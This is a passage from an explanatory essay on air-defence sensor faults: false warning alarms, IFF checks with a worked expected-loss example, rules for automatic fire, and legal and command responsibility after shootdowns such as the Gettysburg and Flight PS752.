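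This is a fallback rule, a restriction set in advance for times when sensor health is poor or unknown. It used an existing rating. *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978), by Carter's national security adviser, counted seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's assessed confidence had been "no" in every one. The rule's drawback is that the bombers would start their engines later in a real attack if the confirmation was slow. A missile from a submarine might leave them little time to escape.

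Under the old orders, SAC started its bombers' engines while its officers checked, a precaution that took little effort and could be reversed. Hart and Goldwater defended it because nobody could send the bombers to attack without many further decisions. But repeated precautions have drawbacks, and Brown worried that false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. The precaution also has to be reversible in practice. In Iraq in 2003, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to ready status as a preparatory step, and a battery in automatic mode fired.

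The comparison with sensors would have been harder if the Soviet Union had been launching missiles for some other reason. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the false alarms might have gone much worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one initially appeared to be on a path that might reach the United States. The sensors had correctly detected missiles, so the officers needed to know where they would land. A White House memo in Foreign Relations of the United States records that the conference ended after five minutes, once the impact point was clear.

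The changes did not end false reports. In September 1985, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* told Congress that they were still occurring.

In the Soviet alarm of September 1983, unlike in the American ones, the satellites themselves were wrong. They registered reflected sunlight as the flames of a handful of missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A call to the satellite control centre would only have confirmed the warning, so a useful check had to come from radars or from judging whether such a small attack made sense. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. The public account is weak evidence about exactly what he checked and how long he took, because it relies heavily on what he and a few other Soviet officers said years later, and there is no public inquiry report comparable to the American ones.

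### The value of one more check

In the earlier IFF example, a track that does not reply has a 69% chance of being hostile if the IFF is healthy and a 16% chance if it is degraded. Suppose that letting a hostile aircraft through is three times as bad as shooting down a friendly one. This number, like the rest of the example, is invented.

If q is the probability that a track is hostile, and m is the cost of missing a hostile aircraft, measured in friendly aircraft, firing has an expected loss of 1 − q and holding fire has an expected loss of mq. Firing is the better choice when

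q > 1 / (1 + m)

With m = 3, the threshold is 25%. A crew that knew the state of their IFF would fire at a silent track if the IFF was healthy and hold fire if it was degraded.

Now suppose the crew do not know. Before the track appears, there is a 30% chance that the IFF is degraded, as there would be three days after its last check. For 10,000 tracks, a tenth of them hostile:

| | IFF healthy | IFF degraded | Total |
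|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Silent hostile aircraft | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Silent friends | 315 | 1,620 | 1,935 |
| Chance that a silent track is hostile | 69% | 16% | 34% |

Silence is also evidence that the IFF is degraded. Of the 2,935 silent tracks, 1,920 appear when it is degraded, so silence raises the chance of a degraded IFF from 30% to 65%. Weighting the first probability by 70% and the second by 30% ignores this change and gives 53%, which is too high.

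The correct probability that a silent track is hostile, 34%, is still above the threshold for firing, so the crew should fire if they can't check. If they fired on all 2,935 silent tracks, they would shoot down 1,935 friendly aircraft, an expected loss of 0.66 per track.

With a perfect, instant check, the crew would hold fire on the 1,920 tracks that appear when the IFF is degraded. They would still shoot down 315 friendly aircraft and would let 300 hostile ones through, which counts as a loss of 900. The expected loss drops to 1,215 ÷ 2,935 = 0.41. The check saves 1,620 friendly aircraft compared with firing at every silent track, which would have stopped the 300 hostile ones.

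An imperfect check can still reduce the loss. The test on five friendly aircraft has a 91% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate, and it would reduce the loss to 0.45 if the crew already had the result.

Delay reduces the gain, because some of the 700 hostile aircraft that the crew would fire at after a good result may get through while they are checking:

| Share of these hostile aircraft that get through because of the delay | Expected loss per silent track |
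|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.56 |
| 34% | 0.66 |

At 34%, the check is no better than firing immediately. In the first section's missile example, the crew had to decide within 12 seconds to have time for two shots, or within 26 seconds to have time for one. A check of up to 12 seconds would therefore still allow two shots, and a longer one would give up the second. A check of more than 26 seconds would leave no time to fire, and the expected loss would be 1.02, the same as never firing.

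The result also depends on what the battery is defending. If missing an attacker would be more than 5.4 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the crew should fire even when the IFF is degraded, because 16% is then above the threshold. The check would then be useless, since no result could change the decision. The defenders of an aircraft carrier might be in that position, which gives them a strong reason to find IFF faults earlier.

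### Can anyone verify a sensor in seconds?

One objection is that these last-second checks are mostly for show, because a person who glances at a green label is only trusting whoever designed it. Some missiles also leave too little time to deliberate. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that anyone deciding to use lethal force must have enough time to do so.

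The objection is right that nobody will find a broken power supply or a wrong north reference in ten seconds. But the officers in 1979 noticed serious problems with the apparent attack in less than a minute, because others had already built independent feeds and knew that the sensors were working. An air-defence battery crew has even less time, and there are three main ways to help them.

Checking earlier is the least controversial option. If the IFF passed a perfect check an hour ago, the chance of a fault is 0.5%, and a silent track has a 68% chance of being hostile. Another instant check would then reduce the expected loss by less than 0.01 friendly aircraft, compared with 0.25 when the chance of a fault was 30%.

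Early checks take up operating time. A radar that stops for half a minute every hour to test itself detects nothing 0.8% of the time, and an attack may get through in that half minute unless a neighbouring radar covers the gap. Interrogating friendly aircraft also requires transmitting, which can reveal the battery's position.

**Authorising fire in advance** moves the deliberation to a time when people can do it properly. Devitt compares this to patients' written instructions for their future medical care. Commanders would study a fast system in slowed-down simulations, then decide what it may do and when. Devitt proposes this method but leaves the actual limits to those who deploy each system.

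Under CNAS's principles, a weapon may finish an attack without further supervision if it stays within the area, time and other bounds that people have authorised. Those people need enough information about how the weapon performs and where it will operate, and commanders must act if they have evidence that it is not performing as expected. For a battery, the authorisation might cover fast objects from one direction for four hours, if the radar's alignment has passed a check within the last hour.

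Two American weapons show how much a weapon's surroundings matter. CAPTOR was a deep-water mine that fired a torpedo at submarines. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence officials never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong objects, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

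Narrow limits on advance permission to fire let through attacks from an unexpected direction or at an unexpected time, while wide limits put more friendly forces at risk. The limits also depend on accurate sensors. If the misaligned Iranian unit that shot down Flight PS752 in 2020 had held advance permission to fire at aircraft from the west, its false bearing would have placed the airliner inside the permitted area. The permission therefore has to lapse when a sensor check fails or becomes too old.

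**Restricting automatic fire** is the remaining option when the crew do not know whether the sensors are healthy. The simplest rule is to hold fire on every silent track. In the IFF example, this has a higher expected loss than firing at them all (1.02 instead of 0.66). Holding fire is better only if the chance that the IFF is degraded, estimated before any track is silent, is above 52%.

A more useful rule turns off automatic fire and requires a person to find other evidence:

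| IFF health | Automatic fire | Fire by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with a recent check | Within authorised limits | Under the normal rules of engagement |
| Unknown | Off | With one independent sign that the track is hostile |
| Known to be degraded | Off | With the same evidence, and no weight on a missing reply |

If this rule spares half of the 1,935 silent friendly aircraft, it reduces the total loss as long as it lets through fewer than 32% of the 1,000 silent hostile ones. Whether a real crew could do that well depends on the evidence they have and how they interpret it. The officers on USS Vincennes fired even though they had an accurate altitude reading that contradicted the reported dive.

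An enemy who learns of the rule has a reason to jam the IFF just before an attack, since that would turn off automatic fire. An exception for self-defence would reduce this danger, but the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 believed it was defending itself. Written rules may also fail under pressure, as Iran's rule on holding fire did before Flight PS752 was shot down. A software lock would be harder to ignore, but it could stop a crew from firing at a real missile.

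Taking time to confirm targets is most dangerous in a mass attack, which is the main reason for having an automatic mode. If a crew need 15 seconds to confirm each target and eight missiles arrive within a minute, they can confirm only four, and the other four get through. A commander who expects such an attack may reasonably lift this requirement and accept more risk to friendly aircraft. The order should have a time limit, and friendly aircraft should be warned to stay away while it is in force.

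## Responsibility when sensors mislead a commander

When a unit fires at the wrong aircraft, its commander may lose command, prosecutors may bring charges, and an inquiry will try to establish what happened. These processes have different standards, and a hidden sensor fault affects each differently.

### Losing a command, committing a crime and explaining an event

Command accountability means that commanders answer for whatever their units do, including mistakes they neither made nor knew about. The usual penalty is losing command, which doesn't require proof of fault. In February 2026 the US Navy dismissed the captain of the destroyer USS Truxtun after it collided with a supply ship, while the collision was still under investigation. The Navy generally gives "loss of confidence" as a blanket reason for dismissing senior leaders (Ceder, 2026, *Navy fires commanding officer of USS Truxtun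 following collision with supply ship*).

Criminal liability is much narrower. A prosecutor normally has to prove that the accused intended the harm, knew it would follow, or was careless enough for the law to punish. A commander who honestly believed that an airliner was a missile did not intend to kill its passengers.

Explaining the event means reconstructing what the sensors measured, what the computer did with the measurements and what each person saw. This is separate from assigning blame, but fair blame depends on it, because without an explanation nobody can tell a careless commander from a careful one whose equipment had a fault that triggered no warning.

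| | What it requires | Effect of a hidden sensor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Command accountability | Proof that the unit did it | The commander still answers for it, but replacing the commander does not repair the fault |
| Criminal liability | Intent, knowledge or serious carelessness | Harder to prove, because the commander believed the display |
| Explanation | Records from before and during the engagement | May be impossible if the system kept only the merged picture |

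A government can also pay compensation when nobody is guilty of a crime. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

### What a commander must verify before firing

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Defensive fire counts as an attack under the treaty. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regards the duty as customary law, which binds every state.

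States usually take "feasible" to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Nobody can realign a radar in 26 seconds, but a second IFF query or a call to another unit may be feasible. Checking the radar's alignment against a surveyed mark may have been easy that morning. Lawyers can dispute how long before an attack the duty begins, but for a battery on standing alert, the planning surely includes the decision to place it beside an airport or leave it in automatic mode.

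The law judges a mistake by the information available at the time. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, over the destruction of homes in northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, but the tribunal judged his decision on the situation as it appeared to him.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if the accused lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires because of it. Attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional, so even a careless mistake may be a defence. National law can be stricter. American military law punishes dereliction of duty through neglect, even if the person's beliefs were honest.

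Whether a mistake was reasonable depends on what the commander knew about the sensors. In the earlier IFF example, firing at a silent track was the better choice if the IFF was healthy and the worse one if it was degraded. A commander who has good reason to think the IFF is healthy acts reasonably in firing, even if it has just failed. Firing is unreasonable if the commander knows the IFF has failed, or has heard of repeated failures and never asked about them. If a technician found the fault and told nobody, much of the responsibility lies with the technician, or with whoever designed a system in which fault reports go no further than a maintenance log.

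Article 57 protects civilians and does not cover friendly military jets, so the Gettysburg shootdown was a matter for American military discipline. Shooting down an airliner can also raise questions under the laws of war.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates if the commander knew or "should have known" of them in the circumstances and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a narrower test, which required the superior to have had information giving notice of possible crimes. A captain with a folder of unread reports would have had such notice, but one who had no reports and never asked for any might be guilty only under the Rome Statute.

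Command responsibility fits sensor faults badly because it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A radar can't commit a crime, and an operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile usually hasn't committed one. But the doctrine's "should have known" test is still useful in military discipline, where it can be applied to whether the commander should have known about the fault.

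### The captain of the Gettysburg

Many naval officers would say that a sensor fault leaves no gap in responsibility, because the captain answers for everything on board. After a 2008 fire on an aircraft carrier, U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Command Investigation into the Fire That Occurred Onboard USS George Washington* insisted that a captain must be "constantly aware of his ship's deficiencies", however many other important matters he had to deal with. There is a good practical argument for this strictness. Captains who will lose command whatever the cause of a failure have a strong reason to ask about faults before each watch, and they gain nothing by avoiding finding out.

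But strict accountability improves a captain's behaviour only when the captain can find the fault. It also doesn't identify the fault's cause. A new captain on the Gettysburg would have had the same IFF software, and other ships had the same fault.

The inquiry into the Gettysburg shootdown judged the captain's decision against the information available to him, rather than holding him responsible merely because he was in command. Breaking Defense quotes the finding that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", but TWZ prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable". Reasonableness is a common legal test, so a military court would need the exact wording.

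According to TWZ, the finding took account of the deficient equipment and the watchstanders' lack of proficiency, and held that the captain had "the ability to have understood and mitigated both". Much of the case against him depends on that ability, because if he could have learned of the faults and acted on them, he had a real chance to avoid the mistake.

The public evidence for that is mixed. The faults had lasted for weeks, and he was the strike group's air defence commander as well as the ship's captain, so he had the time and authority to ask about them. Other information also suggested that the jets were friendly. But TWZ reports that nobody had properly passed information about the failures up the chain of command. The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, "both in and beyond his control", had constrained him. Published accounts do not establish what anyone had told him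 about the IFF that night.

The inquiry also concluded that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, included himself among those who could have acted. According to Seck, he wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group, given its proficiency and the state of its equipment. A fleet commander can change a mission or give a group more time to train together, which a ship's captain cannot do alone.

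Reports differ on whether the captain, Justin Hodges, lost his command because of the incident. Seck says the Navy relieved him in January 2025, and mentions this alongside its other accountability actions. But Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reported at the time that he handed over the ship at a ceremony at sea on 30 January, and that Navy officials called the change regular and on schedule. He had commanded the ship since February 2023, which fits the standard two-year tour that The Washington Times describes.

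The confusion may come from the word "relieved", which the Navy uses for both routine handovers and dismissals. In its summary of the deployment's four accidents, U.S. Fleet Forces Command said that the captain of the carrier Harry S. Truman, which had collided with a merchant ship, was dismissed for loss of confidence. It mentioned no dismissal for the Gettysburg. Hodges therefore probably left on schedule, though he may still have received a reprimand.

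The Navy says it took appropriate action but redacted the names and any penalties. A senior officer told reporters that he felt no "obligation to publish those results to the world", according to TWZ. Redaction protects the people involved, but other crews cannot learn whether the Navy punished somebody for ignoring a known fault or for believing a faulty screen. Investigators also found that the aircrew were upset by what they saw as a lack of accountability and of action to prevent a repeat, and said this was why accounts of the incident appeared on social media without permission.

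### A real chance to know

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, there may be nobody it would be fair to hold responsible. The programmer could not predict what it would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. A silent sensor fault raises a milder form of the problem. A person decided to fire, but the evidence against firing was missing from the display, and it seems unfair to blame them for not using information they had no way to get.

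This argument is strong for the last few seconds, but commanders can usually find out earlier whether their sensors work. Before a watch, a commander can ask when each sensor last passed a check, and can turn off automatic fire if nobody knows. Somebody is also responsible for the decision to send a crew into battle without this information.

The commander must have had a realistic chance to learn of the fault. If the IFF fault is item 214 of 300 on a maintenance computer's list, the commander could in theory have read it, but that should not count as knowing about it. The commander also needs the authority to act. A captain who reports a broken interrogator and is ordered to stay on station has done more than one who never asked, and the officer who gave the order has accepted the risk.

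This standard gives different answers in the cases of the Tornado, Flight PS752 and the Gettysburg:

| Case | Who had a realistic chance to find the fault | What nobody on the firing unit could easily have found |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The battery and its headquarters, for the missing Mode 1 codes | The aircraft's probable power failure |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | The Iranian crew, by checking their north reference, and their commanders if the radar had been on for long | Why a message to the coordination centre did not arrive |
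| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The previous watch, the captain and the strike group, for the recurring IFF faults | The software defect behind the faults |

A person can therefore be responsible for one part of a failure and blameless for another. The Patriot crew could not have repaired another aircraft's transponder, but their headquarters could have asked whether the battery had its codes before letting it operate beside a return route.

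### Operators, buyers and testers

Operators are often the easiest people to blame because they were the last to act. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. The blame falls on the operator and protects the system's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

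The Gettysburg's operators, who did not know that the IFF was faulty, may be an example. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken accountability actions "across all the operators involved". Punishing them for skipping a procedure that would have identified the jets would be easier to defend than punishing them for trusting equipment the Navy had given them.

Operators still have choices when their equipment is faulty. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available to anyone who looked. The Iranian operator who fired at PS752 was under orders to hold fire if he could not reach the coordination centre. Excusing every operator whose equipment had a fault would weaken the incentive to look for errors, so an inquiry has to examine what each operator could see and do.

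The people who buy, test and certify a system have much more time than the commander who uses it. A designer can spend months deciding what the screen should show when the interrogator fails, while the commander has seconds. Officials also see patterns across many ships and batteries. Mode 4 had poor results in exercises before the Iraq war. A battery commander could not have fixed it, but the officials who managed the programme could have tried.

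The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to soldiers who acted on wrong information in *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995). In 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar after officials told them that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control. There was no bomb in the car. The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what they were told and did not fault them for firing, but it ruled, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life through its planning and control of the operation. It thus considered the soldiers' honesty separately from the quality of the information others had given them. The case concerned a police-style operation, so its reasoning may not apply to a battle.

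Lawsuits against manufacturers face greater obstacles. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by relatives of people killed on Flight 655 against the United States and companies that helped build Aegis, because American law bars such claims over combat. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect, even outside combat, if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about.

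There is a reasonable case for some of this protection. Without it, companies might refuse to build risky equipment the government needs, or add the cost of lawsuits to its price. The conditions also give suppliers a reason to disclose faults. Once the government accepts a disclosed fault, responsibility should move to the official who accepted it. In practice, though, hundreds of people may have had a part in that decision.

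When everyone shares responsibility, nobody may have enough of it to act. Requiring a signature at each stage would help. The test director would sign a statement of the conditions tested and the faults not yet fixed, a senior official would sign to accept those faults, and the commander would sign for the sensor checks before a watch. If the software later fails in a condition that nobody tested, investigators would know who approved its use there.

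A new American instruction does something like this for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction took effect on 8 September 2026 and keeps developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code they generate or modify with AI. People must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety. This makes it easier to find who approved a faulty change, though an inquiry would still have to show that the change contributed to a death.

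### Prosecutions and lawsuits over Flight PS752

For three days, Iran denied any part in the loss of PS752 and blamed a technical fault in the aircraft, according to Radio Farda's *پیگیری خانوادههای جانباختگان پرواز ۷۵۲ به اصلاح مقررات هوایی بینالمللی انجامید*, a Persian-language report. It then admitted that its missiles had hit the airliner.

In April 2023 Iran's judiciary announced that a military court had convicted ten members of the armed forces. The court sentenced the commander of the Tor unit to 13 years in prison and the other nine to terms of one to three years. According to the judiciary, the commander had fired without authorisation. The association of victims' families rejected the proceedings and continued to demand an international case.

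If the judiciary's account is accurate, the misaligned radar was only a partial excuse. It could explain why the crew thought the aircraft was hostile, but not why they fired without an answer from the coordination centre, since they would have known they had none. The difference between the sentences is still hard to evaluate. The man in charge of the vehicle received by far the heaviest punishment, though senior officers had put the vehicle beside an open airport.

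Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing Iran in two international cases. The first is based on the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty against sabotage of civil aircraft. PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline* records that the four countries requested binding arbitration in December 2022. The two sides did not agree within six months on how to organise it, which allowed the four to go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states.

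The International Court of Justice (2025) gave the four countries until 16 October 2024 to file their written case, and they met the deadline. It gave Iran until 16 October 2025 to reply, but Iran instead objected that the court had no jurisdiction and that the claim was inadmissible. Under the court's rules, such objections suspend the arguments about what happened. The four countries answered the objections in May 2025.

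The second case began in January 2024 at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. It concerns Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's council decided in March 2025 that it could hear the case, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the following month. Perepechko's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash. Iran appeals court decision to consider case* reports Iran's argument that the four countries complained without first holding proper direct negotiations. ICAO paused its proceedings to wait for the court.

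The four countries filed their answer to the appeal on 27 March 2026, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). PS752 Justice listed no judgment in either case as of August 2026. More than six years later, the international proceedings were still about jurisdiction, and no international court had ruled on whether a misaligned radar explained the shootdown.

An honest mistake might be a stronger defence under the Montreal Convention than under Article 3 *bis*. The Convention covers people who destroy an aircraft "unlawfully and intentionally", so Iran could argue that a crew who thought they were firing at a missile did not commit the offence. Article 3 *bis* does not contain those words. Iran might still argue that a state does not use weapons "against civil aircraft" if it does not know that the aircraft is civil, but the text supports that argument less.

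Under current rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the safety investigation, so Iran investigated its own missile unit after the shootdown. The case led ICAO to adopt an amendment on such conflicts of interest, which takes effect on 23 November 2028. Radio Farda reports, citing the families' association, that the amendment proposes ways to keep an investigation independent, including handing it to another country and releasing verified facts promptly. The amendment will help only if the country that fired cooperates, because that country will still hold the missile unit's records.

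### What the military rules require

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 required systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

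These duties are useful, but the directive did not define how much human judgment is appropriate. It also let designers decide what feedback to give, so a single green light might satisfy it. The directive required special approval from senior officials for some autonomous weapons, but exempted systems that defend ships and bases against very fast or mass attacks under an operator's supervision, which is how crews often use Aegis and Patriot. The exempted systems still had to be tested.

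The directive binds the department's staff, but it is internal policy. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and it gives victims' families no right to sue.

Other American policy is moving towards more automation. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the doctrine's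 new chapter is about future systems. If the Pentagon builds those systems, a commander will have fewer chances to notice that a sensor is wrong.

Britain's equivalent for AI is Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice the ministry's ethical principles, one of which is that human responsibility for AI-enabled systems "must be clearly established". Major parts of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The directive part is mandatory within the ministry, but like 3000.09 it is not a statute. The publication covers only AI, so it would apply to a model that mislabels tanks but not to an ordinary radar with a wrong north reference.

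| Rule | Main duty | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | "Do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian | Yes, for states that ratified it, and probably for all others as custom |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Within the US Defense Department |
| JSP 936 | Human responsibility "must be clearly established" | Within the UK Ministry of Defence |
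| UN review conference, November 2026 | Develop an international instrument within two years | It commits governments to more work and sets no rules for weapons |

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At a five-day review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

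Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions need consensus, so any member can block them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

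The mandate goes further than another round of discussions, as Nakamitsu says, but a binding rule is unlikely before 2028 and would apply only to countries that join. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which could cover a weapon whose sensors often fail without warning. A treaty that only required a human to approve each attack would do less, since officers on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg approved their mistaken attacks.

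### The record an inquiry needs

These rules contain little about what a command system has to record while a crew is fighting. The new American software instruction does require a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that developers used to generate or test code. This would help explain where a defect came from, but not what an operator saw on a particular night. For that, investigators need records from the system itself:

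| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, before the computer builds tracks | Whether the sensor detected something or the software created it |
| Settings, including alignment, blanked sectors and IFF codes, and who changed them | Whether the crew or someone else set the sensor wrongly |
| Health flags and test results | When the fault began and who could have known |
| Exact version of the software and any trained model | Whether it was the version that testers had approved |
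| What each operator's screen showed, and every button press | Whether a warning reached the person who fired |
| Orders and voice messages, with times | Who gave permission, and what they knew at that moment |

Every item has to cover the commander's console as well as the operators', which the tapes on the Vincennes did not.

With the raw data and the right software, engineers can rerun the engagement and change one thing at a time. Suppose the original run labels a friendly jet as a missile. If the label changes to friendly when they restore the lost IFF replies, the IFF fault contributed to the error. If the label stays the same, something else caused the error, perhaps the criteria for a missile. This test shows only what the computer would have done. An accurate copy of the screen makes it easier to judge what the captain would have decided, but cannot prove it.

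The clocks that timestamp warnings and orders have to agree closely enough to put events in order. Suppose the log shows a sensor warning at 23:25:10 and the order to fire at 23:25:14, but the two clocks could differ by up to five seconds. The warning may have come nine seconds before the order or one second after it, so an inquiry could not fairly blame the commander for ignoring it. The system should record each clock's offset from a common reference, because it may be impossible to correct the timestamps later.

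Storage is manageable. Suppose a ship tracks 500 objects, and four sources each send a 200-byte report on every object once a second. The reports total 400,000 bytes a second, which is 35 GB a day, or about 1 TB a month. Raw radar data is far larger. A single receiver channel that takes 20 million samples a second, at four bytes each, produces 6.9 TB a day, and a large radar has many channels. The system could keep the last hour of raw data, about 290 GB per channel, and save it permanently whenever the crew prepares to fire. It should keep settings and health flags much longer, since the Gettysburg's faults had gone on for weeks.

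Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the record. A common method gives each entry a number, called a hash, which the computer calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

The hash function H gives a completely different result if even one character changes. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate all the later hashes. Even then, if the system sends its latest hash to another command every minute, the recalculated hashes will not match the copies held there. The method does not show that the original entry was true. A radar with the wrong north reference would leave an intact record of wrong bearings, so the record has to include the settings too.

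Armed forces have good reason to keep such records secret, because the raw data would show an enemy how far away a radar can detect a missile. An independent investigator with a security clearance could examine the data and publish only what the people involved knew and when. Crews who fear that the log will be used mainly to punish them may also stop reporting faults or discussing doubts on a recorded circuit. The American armed forces already keep some safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones and can promise witnesses confidentiality. This encourages witnesses to speak openly, but it does not help bereaved families if the findings also stay confidential.
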